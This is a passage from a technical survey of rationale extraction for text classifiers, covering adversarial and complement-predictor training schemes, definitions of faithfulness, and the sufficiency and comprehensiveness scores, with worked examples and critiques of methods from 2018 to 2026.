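The loop repeats until the losses settle. The guider also starts from random weights, so its vectors contain little about the label in the first batches, and resembling them does not yet help the selector. The guider probably improves faster than the predictor because it doesn't depend on a good selection. Sha and colleagues cite distillation as their inspiration but train everything together. Distillation more often uses a large, already trained model, which would give the selector a stable target from the beginning.

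For a new text, the selector produces a rationale and the predictor produces a label from it. The guider is not used at this stage. Its label may well differ from the predictor's, but a user would never see the disagreement. The method description does not specify how to turn the soft mask into a list of words to show a user. This requires a cut-off for which words count as selected, and the model must set mask values below it to zero if the prediction is to depend only on the displayed words.

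## Other ways of using an adversary to train rationales

InfoCal's discriminator compares feature vectors, while other methods use an adversary that takes text as input. In their survey, Luo and colleagues group the adversarial methods into one family, in which a parallel model corrects the selector's choices. These methods differ a lot in what the parallel model takes as input, and therefore in what counts as a good rationale.

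### An adversary that reads the leftover words

Suppose a website removes a comment for containing personal attacks and shows the poster the offending words. Lei and colleagues' training method favors selecting only one insult, since one is enough to predict the label and each additional word increases the penalty. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, object that such a rationale can mislead the poster by implying that the other insults were acceptable.

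They add a second predictor, $f_2$, which reads the complement (the words that the selector left out) and learns to predict the label from it. The selector trains to leave nothing there that would help. Its cost for a mask $z$ is

$$[f(x,z)-y]^2+\lambda_1\sum_i z_i+\lambda_1\lambda_2\sum_i|z_i-z_{i-1}|+\lambda_3\,[f_2(x,1-z)-f_2(x,0)]^2$$

The first three terms are Lei and colleagues' objective, with $f$ as the ordinary predictor. In the last term, $f_2(x,0)$ is the adversary's output for a fully masked comment, so the selector is penalized whenever the complement moves the adversary's output away from this default. Maximizing the adversary's error would have been a worse objective, because the selector could then improve its score by leaving misleading words in the complement, the adversary could learn to reverse its predictions, and the two might keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

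Carton and colleagues set the model's default output to 0.05, since a comment with no visible attack is probably harmless. If a comment contains two insults and the selector picks only one, the adversary might read the other and output 0.90. With their $\lambda_3$ of 1, the penalty is $(0.90 - 0.05)^2$, or about 0.72. Selecting the second insult as an isolated word adds only 0.0075 to the loss at their settings. At the optimum, the rationale contains every attack in the comment and is empty if the comment is harmless.

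If the selector masks attacks and leaves harmless comments intact, the adversary can predict the label from the gaps in the complement alone. Carton and colleagues address this by sorting each training batch by label and giving about half of the comments the mask of a comment from the opposite end of the batch. The gaps then carry little information about the label while the adversary trains.

The dataset contained roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments, and 40 students marked the attacks in 1,089 of them. Adding the adversary raised recall, the share of marked words that the rationale includes, from 0.49 to 0.58, while precision stayed at 0.48. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Individual students averaged 0.55 when compared with the majority of the other annotators. The penalty for each word in the rationale was two and a half times as high in the version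 with the adversary, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the higher recall.

The gain is modest, though, and setting the default to 0.05 had already added about as much, raising F1 from 0.44 to 0.49. One reason for the modest gain is that the model without the adversary did not stop at the first insult as reliably as the theory predicts. When Carton and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from its rationales that had several phrases, the training objective improved in 65% of cases. The selector was therefore including phrases it did not need, apparently to guard against a wrong prediction.

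### The three-player game

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, independently arrived at a similar game for a different reason. They were worried about degeneration, where the selector and predictor settle on a code, such as selecting a full stop for good reviews and a comma for bad ones. The real evidence then stays in the unselected text, where a third player, the complement predictor, can find it.

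Let $L_p$ be the predictor's cross-entropy on the rationale and $L_c$ the complement predictor's cross-entropy on the complement. Each predictor minimizes its own loss, while the selector minimizes

$$L_p+\lambda_g\max(0,\;L_p-L_c+h)+\text{penalties on length and switches}$$

The margin $h$ sets how much higher the complement's loss must be than the rationale's. With $h=0.30$, a rationale loss of 0.05 and a complement loss of 0.20 give a penalty of 0.15 before weighting. The penalty falls to zero when the complement loss reaches 0.35 and stays there if the loss rises further. In a balanced two-class task, a predictor with no information has a loss of 0.69, so a larger margin would be impossible to meet.

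If both predictors are as good as they can be, their losses equal the remaining uncertainty about the label, $H(Y\mid Z)$ for the rationale and $H(Y\mid Z^c)$ for the complement. Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale is optimal if it meets three conditions:

- it predicts the label as well as the full text does;
- the complement leaves at least $h$ more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does;
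- the rationale stays within set limits on its length and number of pieces.

The proof is short, because each condition minimizes one part of the selector's loss. (The printed losses have a stray minus sign in front of each cross-entropy, but the argument works once it is removed.) It also follows that if any rationale meets all three conditions, every optimal one does. But such a rationale may not exist. If a review praises a beer's appearance in five separate sentences, an eight-word rationale is unlikely to leave the rest of the review uninformative, and the optimum is then a compromise among the terms of the loss.

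Yu and colleagues also changed the selector. An ordinary selector has to infer the label while choosing words. Their "introspective" selector first runs a pretrained classifier on the full text, then selects words given both the text and the predicted label. This tends to make predictions more accurate, but it also makes it easier for the selector to encode the label in its choice of words instead of selecting evidence for it.

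Both effects appeared on short beer reviews that discuss only appearance, with rationales of about eight words:

| Model | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

For the two models without an adversary, Yu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on the complement to get the values in the last column. Without the adversary, the introspective selector left almost all the evidence in the complement. Adding the adversary corrected much of this but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. With the ordinary selector, the adversary made little difference to the complement results, at least on this task.

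Even with the adversary, the complement allows a correct prediction almost three-quarters of the time, compared with 51.3% for an empty complement. These models are therefore some way from the optimum in the theorem, which may be unavoidable with eight-word rationales. People who saw only the complement also did better than chance. They guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time with the full three-player model and 63.5% of the time with Lei and colleagues' model.

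### Evidence for each class

Both complement games select a single set of words, even when the text supports more than one label, as when a review praises a beer's foam and complains about its colour. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), which instead extracts a separate rationale for every label, including the wrong ones.

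For the label "positive", the game has three players. A factual selector picks words from positive reviews, a counterfactual selector picks words from negative reviews, and a discriminator reads a rationale and estimates the probability that it came from the factual selector. A second trio does the same for "negative". With $t$ as the label, $z^f$ as a factual rationale and $z^c$ as a counterfactual one, the discriminator $d_t$ maximizes

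$$P(Y=t)\,\mathbb E\big[\log d_t(z^f)\mid Y=t\big]+P(Y\neq t)\,\mathbb E\big[\log(1-d_t(z^c))\mid Y\neq t\big]$$

Both selectors are trained to raise $d_t$ on their own rationales, within limits on length and switches. The factual selector therefore cooperates with the discriminator, while the counterfactual selector works against both.

The counterfactual selector does best by copying the factual one, but it can select only words that occur in its own texts. Suppose "gorgeous" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and the two labels are equally common. If the factual selector picks the word whenever it occurs, the counterfactual selector can match this in at most 2% of its reviews. A discriminator that receives "gorgeous" can then assign a probability of $0.20/(0.20+0.02)$, or 0.91, to the rationale being factual. A comma appears in nearly every review of either kind,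 so the counterfactual selector can copy it perfectly and the discriminator can do no better than 0.50, which means the factual selector gains nothing by picking uninformative symbols.

Chang and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about the optimum. A good rationale for a label consists of words that are more common in texts with that label than in other texts, and the factual selector picks the set of such words that carries the most information about the label. The proof assumes that a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently given the label. Real reviews don't meet these assumptions, but the argument about copying probably extends to codes that use word order, since the counterfactual selector can also choose, say, the first comma in a review.

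CAR makes a more questionable assumption when it is applied to new texts. Their true labels are unknown, so it always runs its selectors in factual mode. The factual selector for "positive" was trained only on positive reviews, but it must now find praise in negative ones too. Chang and colleagues justify this by noting that the factual and counterfactual selectors follow the same strategy at the optimum, but a trained model may not have reached that optimum.

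On beer reviews, with about a tenth of the words selected, CAR's rationales agreed with human annotations better than those of Lei and colleagues' model on appearance (F1 of 59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much worse on aroma (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that annotated passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism, so a rationale for one label should leave part of the passage out. If so, the low score is partly due to a flaw in the comparison. But they also found CAR selecting words about the wrong aspect to reach its target length.

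The same thing happens when a text contains no evidence for a label. Hotel reviews tend to be brief and clear about cleanliness, and there CAR's counterfactual rationales fooled people about the sentiment 69% of the time, often with text about other aspects of the hotel. In one beer review with a positive label for appearance, the text selected as evidence against that label was "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. Because the method has to select something, a class-wise rationale doesn't show that a text contains real evidence for the class.

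### A baseline that is not an adversary

The feature-selection method in *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) resembles these games in structure, since it trains a selector and a predictor beside a third network, the baseline, which receives every feature. But no network is trained to defeat another. The baseline minimizes its own prediction error, and the selector uses the baseline's loss only as a standard of comparison.

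The standard corrects a weakness of REINFORCE as Lei and colleagues used it, where each update lowers the probability of every sampled mask, good or bad. INVASE subtracts the baseline's loss on the same text. With $\ell(z)$ as the predictor's loss for mask $z$, and leaving out the penalty on the number of features, the gradient for the selector is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\ell(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(\ell(z)-\ell_{base})\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid x)\big]$$

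In Zhang's case, suppose the baseline's loss is 0.05. A mask with a loss of 0.45 gets a weight of +0.40, and the update makes it less likely. A mask with a loss of 0.01 gets −0.04, and the update makes it more likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because $\ell_{base}$ doesn't depend on the mask and $\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid x)$ averages to zero over all masks. It only makes the estimate less noisy, and *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) likewise describes the baseline as a way to reduce variance.

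Later papers describe INVASE's goal in two seemingly conflicting ways, but both amount to minimizing the predictor's loss, since the baseline's loss on the full input is fixed for a given text. According to *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024), the selector learns to find a small set of features that gives predictions like those from the full input. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) describes the goal as beating the full input's predictions by as much as possible.

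So removing the baseline would not change which rationale is best, whereas removing the complement predictor would. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general theory of explanations that work by withholding features, describes INVASE's optimum as the set of features with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for each feature. According to the paper, methods of this type are also liable to select only one of several correlated features. This is the same problem as with the second insult, and INVASE's baseline does not address it.

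### One model in all three roles

Brinner and Zarrieß keep the complement game's objective but drop the separate players. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In one pass over the full text, it outputs a probability for each class and, for each class $c$, a mask $m^c$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every word. Training on one text then goes as follows:

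1. Run the model $M$ on the full text $x$ to get class probabilities and masks.
2. For each correct class, build a soft rationale and a soft complement by blending the word vectors with an uninformative vector $b$:
$$x^c=m^cx+(1-m^c)b,\qquad \bar x^c=(1-m^c)x+m^cb$$
3. Run the same model on both altered texts.
4. Lower the following loss, where CE is cross-entropy and $M(\bar x^c)_c$ is the probability of class $c$ given the complement:
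$$\text{CE}(M(x),y)+\sum_{c}\Big[\text{CE}(M(x^c),y)+\max\big(0,\;M(\bar x^c)_c-\alpha\big)\Big]+\text{penalties on length and roughness}$$

The update in step 4 changes the model only through the first pass. The second pass scores the masks, but the model never learns to classify rationales or complements. At the optimum, each rationale is short but sufficient for the model to predict the correct label, and the model gives that label a probability of at most $\alpha$ when it sees only the complement.

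The masks are also smoother than in the older models. The model outputs a score and a spread for each word, then adds part of the score to nearby words, with less going to words farther away. A score of 3 with a spread of 4 adds about 2.3 to an adjacent word and 0.3 to a word three places away. A sigmoid then turns the totals into mask values. This smoothing favours whole phrases, which people also tend to mark.

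Brinner and Zarrieß expect stable training for two main reasons. First, blending replaces sampling, so training uses exact gradients instead of noisy REINFORCE estimates. Second, the classifier always trains on complete texts, so it does not depend on the selection. This prevents a feedback loop in the older design, where an untrained selector chooses poor words, the predictor adapts to them, and training then reinforces those choices. The selector also can't determine the label by encoding it in the rationale, because the classifier does not take its label from the rationale.

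On movie reviews, the method had a classification F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.955 for their version of the three-player game. Removing the highest-scoring words reduced the probability of the correct class by 0.851, compared with 0.354 for the three-player model, averaged over 19 cut-offs from 5% to 95% of the words. The gap is less surprising because the method's training loss directly rewards this drop, though the three-player game has a similar aim. On abstracts from invasion biology, the method again did better when the test removed the top words (0.697 against 0.472), but worse when the test kept only those words, which lowered the correct class's probability by 0.088, compared with 0.017 for the three-player model. These scores don't measure stability directly, because the main comparison leaves out variation between training runs.

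The change of design has two drawbacks. The label no longer comes from the selected words alone, which was the main advantage of an in-built rationale. The complement test is also weaker. Yu and colleagues' complement predictor learns to use any evidence left behind, while Brinner and Zarrieß's model has never trained on texts with missing words. It may assign a low probability because the altered text is unlike its training data, even if plenty of evidence remains. However, Brinner and Zarrieß's model is the one whose decision needs explaining, and a separate adversary might find evidence in the complement that this model never uses.

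### Omitted evidence and mismatched features

If the selector leaves out "he stole a VIVO X9" in Zhang's case, the phrase stays in the complement, and a complement predictor can use it to predict the crime. This directly raises the selector's loss. InfoCal's discriminator penalizes the omission only if it makes the predictor's vector distinguishable from the guider's.

Complement games also require more complete rationales. Suppose the case description later adds that Zhang confessed to stealing the phone. "He stole a VIVO X9" may be enough to bring the predictor's vector close to the guider's, and InfoCal's penalty on each selected word then discourages the selector from adding the confession. A complement predictor could still identify theft from the confession, so a complement game pushes the selector to include both. A defendant who wants to know everything that counted against him would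 probably prefer the longer rationale, while someone checking hundreds of predictions might prefer the shorter one.

A direct objective does not guarantee a detailed training signal, however. Carton and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both train the selector with REINFORCE, which gives it one number for the whole mask. InfoCal gives each word its own gradient, but that gradient passes through a predictor that may hardly have encountered "stole". Brinner and Zarrieß's method avoids both problems. For word $i$, the effect of the mask on the complement's score is

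$$\frac{\partial M(\bar x^c)_c}{\partial m_i}=(b-x_i)\cdot\nabla_{\bar x_i}M(\bar x^c)_c$$

This derivative is negative if blending "stole" out of the complement would lower the probability of theft. Training then raises the word's mask value as long as that probability is above $\alpha$. A word omitted from the rationale is fully present in the complement, so it gets a useful gradient there, and the classifier has already learned from complete texts what "stole" implies.

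## What it means for a rationale to be faithful

A rationale can be brief and complete and still have little to do with how the model arrived at its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose most theft cases in the training data mention a price, and the classifier predicts theft in Zhang's case because of "RMB 2,198". Highlighting "he stole a VIVO X9" would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the price would be faithful, though a lawyer would find it a strange reason for the charge. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a component that is trained on human-written explanations and then used to explain a model's decisions. It learns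 to produce what people would write, and nothing in its training requires this to match the model's reasons for the decision.

Agreement with human annotations, such as HardKuma's precision on the beer reviews or Carton and colleagues' F1 scores on personal attacks, measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also rule out tests that rely on human-provided answers. People need explanations for wrong predictions too, and a passage that an annotator marked as evidence of theft can't show why a model predicted robbery.

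Measuring whether explanations help people make decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

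### Degrees of faithfulness

Without human judgement, a test of faithfulness needs some other assumption about what counts as a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
2. A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanations differ where the inputs and outputs are nearly the same.
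3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should then change the prediction.

All of these assumptions are doubtful. If every theft description in a dataset included a confession, a model that relied on the act and one that relied on the confession could make identical predictions. The independence assumption fails in a sentence like "Zhang denied that he stole the phone", where the effect of "stole" depends on "denied". Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse this assumption, but the most common tests for rationales depend on it.

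Researchers mostly use these assumptions to find counterexamples showing that a method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation that people can read is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method could be faithful enough for one model, task or region of the input space but not for another. For instance, a legal classifier's rationales might be reliable for theft but not for fraud, where the evidence tends to be spread over the whole description. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and how much is enough would presumably depend on the use.

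### Which model the rationale explains

A selector-predictor model contains two networks, and InfoCal trains another that reads the full text, so "the model's reasoning" is ambiguous.

A rationale could be called faithful if it reflects the predictor's reasoning. In one sense this is easy to achieve, because the predictor receives only the words in the rationale.

A user submits a whole document and gets a label back, so the system in use is the selector and predictor together. Suppose deleting the sentence about the dormitory makes the selector choose "from a black bag on the balcony" instead of "he stole a VIVO X9", and the predicted crime changes to burglary. The label depended on that sentence even though it was never part of the rationale. The original rationale therefore described the predictor's input accurately but didn't fully account for the system's label.

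The phrase could also refer to a separate model that reads the full text, such as InfoCal's guider. That model might rely on words the selector didn't choose, or predict a different crime. The selector's rationale explains that model's prediction only if some evidence shows that the two models rely on the same words.

### Faithful by construction

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, make the case for faithfulness to the predictor. Their framework, FRESH, avoids joint training and works in three steps:

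1. Train a classifier on full texts, and use its attention weights or gradients to give every word an importance score.
2. Select either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a second classifier on these selections alone, and use it for all predictions.

FRESH doesn't sample masks, so it needs neither REINFORCE nor a differentiable substitute. With 30% of each movie review, its best version reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model that read the full review and 0.87 for the best version of Lei and colleagues' model. On single sentences from reviews, where 20% of the text is only three or four words, the corresponding scores were 0.81, 0.90 and 0.74.

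The importance scores in step 1 do not have to be faithful to the first classifier. Jain and colleagues argue that the rationales are still faithful to the second classifier. It receives only the rationale, so no other text can influence its prediction, however complex its internal workings are.

This argument is sound, but it applies to any way of choosing the words. If step 2 selected a random passage from each review, the second classifier would still receive nothing else, so the random passages would be just as "faithful by construction". The argument therefore can't show that the selected words were good evidence or that the selector chose them for their meaning. The selector could even convey the label through its choice of words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot readily explain why it selected a particular rationale, and that they do not clearly understand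 how the second classifier uses it.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the prediction depends on every word in the rationale. The movie reviews average 728 words, so a 30% rationale has about 218, and the prediction might depend on only five of them. The guarantee holds only if the mask completely removes the words outside the rationale, which rules out an unclipped Gumbel-softmax mask at prediction time.

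Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. They point to attention weights, which researchers had regarded as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. By contrast, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, regard models that pass only selected words to the predictor as inherently faithful, assuming the selector and predictor are independent. They compare these models' rationales only with human annotations. This is reasonable for establishing which words the predictor received, but it leaves the system as a whole untested.

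### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. DeYoung and colleagues use it to compare rationales with human annotations, and they also propose two scores for faithfulness that need no annotations. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to class $j$ on the full text $x$, where $j$ is the class that it predicts. With $r$ as the rationale and $x\setminus r$ as the text without it, the scores are

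$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a fall in the model's predicted probability. A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the model should be about as confident with only the rationale as with the full input. It has high comprehensiveness, because the model should lose confidence when the rationale is removed.

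Suppose a full-text classifier gives theft a probability of 0.90 in Zhang's case. The rationale is "he stole a VIVO X9", and the rest of the description mentions his confession. The probability is 0.88 with the rationale alone and 0.85 with the remaining text. Sufficiency is $0.90-0.88=0.02$, which is very good. Comprehensiveness is $0.90-0.85=0.05$, which is poor, because the classifier can still identify the crime from the confession. If removing both passages lowered the probability to 0.30, a rationale containing both would have a comprehensiveness of 0.60.

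The classifier might have used "he stole a VIVO X9", the confession or both when it processed the full text, and we cannot tell which from these numbers. The low score therefore does not mean that the phrase had no effect. The independence assumption does not hold here, since the effect of removing one passage depends on whether the other is still there.

The same numbers could also arise without repeated evidence. If thefts were very common in the training data, the classifier might give theft a probability of 0.84 on an empty text. The rationale would then add only 0.04, and its good sufficiency score would mostly reflect the default prediction. Computing the scores for an empty text or for randomly chosen words would help check for this.

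DeYoung and colleagues did the latter for methods that assign an importance score to each word of a full-text model's input. They averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

| Dataset and method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| Movie reviews, attention | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.417 |
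| Movie reviews, random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.259 |
| Fact checking, LIME | 0.014 | 0.212 | 0.291 |
| Fact checking, attention | 0.122 | 0.037 | 0.235 |
| Fact checking, random | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.244 |

The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method ranks the annotators' words above others. On movie reviews, attention agreed with the annotators much better than LIME did, but LIME scored better on comprehensiveness. So one method can score better than another on plausibility but worse on measured faithfulness. On fact checking, attention had a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random words.

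The formulas are harder to apply to a selector-predictor model, because it is unclear what $m$ should be. If $m(x)$ is the system's actual prediction and $m(r)$ is the predictor's output on the same rationale, the two are equal and sufficiency is always zero. This result only restates the argument from construction. Giving the full text directly to the predictor makes the scores informative, but the predictor was trained only on rationales and may handle a complete document badly.

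Running the whole system again on the remaining text probably gives users something closer to what they want to know. In Zhang's case, the selector could then pick out the confession, and the predictor could again predict theft. A low comprehensiveness score would mean that the system would have reached the same label without the original rationale, but not that the rationale was irrelevant to the first prediction.

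### Predictions from cut-up text

A classifier trained on complete sentences may behave erratically when words are removed, a problem that also affects the complement test in Brinner and Zarrieß's transformer. Suppose that deleting "he stole a VIVO X9" lowers the probability of theft from 0.90 to 0.40. The classifier may have lost its evidence, or it may be responding erratically to a sentence without a subject or verb, and comprehensiveness would be 0.50 in both cases.

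Extreme versions of this behaviour are well documented for images. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, cite earlier experiments in which networks confidently classified images resembling random noise, or switched their prediction after an almost imperceptible change to an image. Any method that searches over altered inputs is especially at risk, because it may find a combination of words that happens to trigger a strange response.

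One approach is to replace the missing words with tokens that the model has learned to ignore. Brinner and Zarrieß use padding tokens, the filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long, because these appeared in training next to texts of every class. Their method also favours smooth masks and adds random noise while searching for a mask, so that the result does not depend on one fragile combination of words. But padding normally appears at the end of a text, so a sentence with padding in the middle is still unusual.

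Retraining is a more thorough remedy. The ROAR method removes a share of the input and trains a new model on what is left, so the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues chose to reuse the existing model instead, which takes less compute and keeps the test about that model. Faithfulness concerns how a particular model made its prediction, whereas retraining measures how well a new model can predict from the remaining text. The new model could learn to identify theft from the confession even if the original classifier had never used it.

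If deleting random words changes the model's prediction as much as deleting the rationale does, the change is poor evidence that the rationale is faithful. This comparison works best when the random words are grouped like those in the rationale, because removing scattered words breaks up many more sentences than removing one passage of the same length.

FRESH and other selector-predictor models avoid part of the problem by training the predictor on rationales from the start. The sufficiency test then gives the predictor its normal kind of input, but the comprehensiveness test does not, because it uses the text left after the rationale is removed.

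### The 2025 study of sufficiency

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is. They computed sufficiency for four small language models, using words that people had marked as rationales in six datasets, which covered tasks including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. They reasoned that if a low score indicates strong evidence, models should identify the words of low-scoring rationales more easily and benefit more from training that directs their attention to those words.

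Neither expectation held up. Across the datasets, sufficiency did not correlate with how well a model could identify the marked words. For BERT, it had a moderate correlation with the benefit of attention training, in the expected direction but not statistically significant. For the other three models, that correlation was weak or absent. Among individual texts, those with the most extreme sufficiency scores often showed the reverse of the predicted pattern. After attention training, BERT's accuracy on argument detection was 62 percentage points higher for the tenth of texts with the highest (nominally worst) scores than for the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo on a grammatical task, but there was almost none for ModernBERT.

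Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding text more than the strength of the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". The formula supports this reading, since a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.53 both give a sufficiency of 0.02, even though the first rationale leaves the prediction nearly certain and the second leaves it undecided.

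However, the reversed pattern is less surprising than it looks, because Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, where ERASER uses that of the predicted label. In a task with two classes, a score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means that its prediction is right. A score can fall below −0.5 only if its prediction is wrong. Some link between high scores and correct predictions therefore follows from how the score is calculated, and it probably carries over to the same kind of model after attention training. The argument for the new name doesn't depend on this result, but the result supports it less strongly than the large gaps suggest.

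In the study, deleting the context and masking it produced similar scores, so the choice between them may matter less than one would fear. But both leave the model with broken sentences and could distort its predictions in the same way. More worryingly, BERT's average scores were positive across the tasks while ModernBERT's were negative overall, even though the texts and human rationales were the same. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the two models may react differently to missing context. If so, comparing sufficiency scores between models is unreliable even when the rationales are identical.

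### Tree-of-Evidence and TEFM

Two systems from 2026 apply these ideas to data beyond ordinary text, and they show how much the choice of score matters. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions about intensive-care patients, such as whether a patient will die in hospital. The units of evidence are hourly windows of vital signs and lab results, and short chunks of radiology reports. The explanation is explicitly meant to be faithful to the prediction the classifier makes when every unit is available.

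The method builds a set of evidence one unit at a time and keeps the eight best sets at each step. For a set $e$ with $K$ units, it maximizes

$$p(e)+\lambda\big(1-|p_{full}-p(e)|\big)-\mu K$$

Here $p_{full}$ is the probability the classifier gives its predicted class on the full input, and $p(e)$ is the probability it gives that class on the set. Nnamdi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.05. If $p_{full}$ is 0.80 and a sixth unit would raise $p(e)$ from 0.76 to 0.79, the first two terms together gain 0.06 and the penalty rises by 0.05, so the unit is barely worth adding.

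The middle term is meant to stop the search from inflating the prediction, but with $\lambda=1$ it only partly does so. Before the penalty for its units, a set with $p(e)=0.80$ scores $0.80+1.00$, and a set with $p(e)=0.90$ scores $0.90+0.90$, which is the same. Exceeding the full model's confidence therefore doesn't raise the score, but it doesn't lower it either.

Nnamdi and colleagues measure sufficiency by how well predictions from the selected evidence separate patients who died from those who survived. They use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. For hospital deaths, it was 0.800 with five units of evidence and 0.806 with the full input. However, the AUROC compares predictions with patients' real outcomes, so evidence that corrected the classifier's mistakes would raise the score while misrepresenting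 its reasoning. A second measure, the average difference between the probabilities predicted from the selected evidence and from the full input, comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It was 0.040 in this task and 0.124 in a dataset from 208 other hospitals, even though the AUROC there was also within 0.02 of the full model's.

Comprehensiveness was low. Removing the five selected units reduced the classifier's confidence in its original prediction by 0.11 on average, and removing 24 units reduced it by only 0.16. One likely reason is that the evidence repeats, since a patient in decline has abnormal readings for many hours. Another is that the classifier always receives a summary of the patient's latest chest X-ray and electrocardiogram, which the method treats as background and never lists as evidence. A prediction "from five units" may therefore depend substantially on information outside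 those five. The classifier was also trained with every unit present, so the objection to predictions from cut-up text also applies to its responses when most hours are blanked out.

Each unit selected in Nnamdi and colleagues' study is a whole hour containing all the patient's measurements. The selection shows which hours reproduce the prediction, but by itself it can't show which measurements within them the classifier used. The researchers' interpretation of one case goes beyond this evidence. The classifier wrongly gave a low risk to a patient who later died, and they say the evidence shows this happened because it focused on stable breathing and ignored signs of failing consciousness.

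In *TEFM*, Hou, Lingdao Sha (not the Sha of InfoCal) and colleagues (2026) work with hospital admissions and network traffic. An encoder compresses each long record into three code tokens, and a language model makes its prediction from these codes. Another network picks out the features of the original record that mattered. It is trained to keep the encoder's output close to what the full record produces, keep a small stand-in classifier's prediction the same, and use few features. The stand-in is necessary because running the language model for every candidate selection would take too much computation and would not provide usable gradients.

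Hou and colleagues define faithfulness as sufficiency plus compactness, so a rationale has to preserve the prediction with as few features as possible. Their definition of sufficiency requires that removing the selected features not harm performance, which reverses the usual meaning, but their training objectives follow the usual one. They test faithfulness by keeping only the selected features, encoding the record again and measuring the language model's accuracy. For predicting hospital deaths, accuracy was 0.821 with all features, 0.747 with TEFM's top 5%, 0.705 with SHAP's top 5% and 0.549 with a random 5%. At 25%, TEFM and SHAP tied at 0.813.

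These are good results for compression, but accuracy is an odd measure of faithfulness. At an accuracy of 0.821, the language model is wrong about 179 patients in every 1,000. A perfectly faithful rationale would reproduce all 179 mistakes. A rationale that corrected 50 of them and changed nothing else would score 0.871, despite misrepresenting 50 of the model's decisions. Agreement with the language model's predictions would be a better test. The main evaluation also has no counterpart to comprehensiveness, so it does not test whether the model would have made the same predictions without the selected features.

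As a second kind of evidence, Hou and colleagues compare rationales with medical literature. In one case, the model gave a 0.957 probability of death, and the selected features included severe sepsis, acute respiratory failure and mechanical ventilation. These are credible reasons to expect a death. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, though, the comparison tests plausibility, and it covers only correct predictions.

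### What readers take a highlight to mean

When a colleague highlights a sentence in a case file and writes "theft" in the margin, we naturally assume that she read the sentence, understood it and based her decision on it. Readers are likely to make the same assumptions about a classifier's highlights. They may think the classifier selected the words because they are strong evidence, and chose the label because of what those words mean.

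The argument from construction supports neither attribution. The selector might have inferred theft from the whole description, then chosen words that would lead the predictor to that label. Or the predictor's output might depend on "VIVO", because most phones in its training data were stolen, and not on "stole" at all. In both cases, the predictor would still have received only "he stole a VIVO X9".

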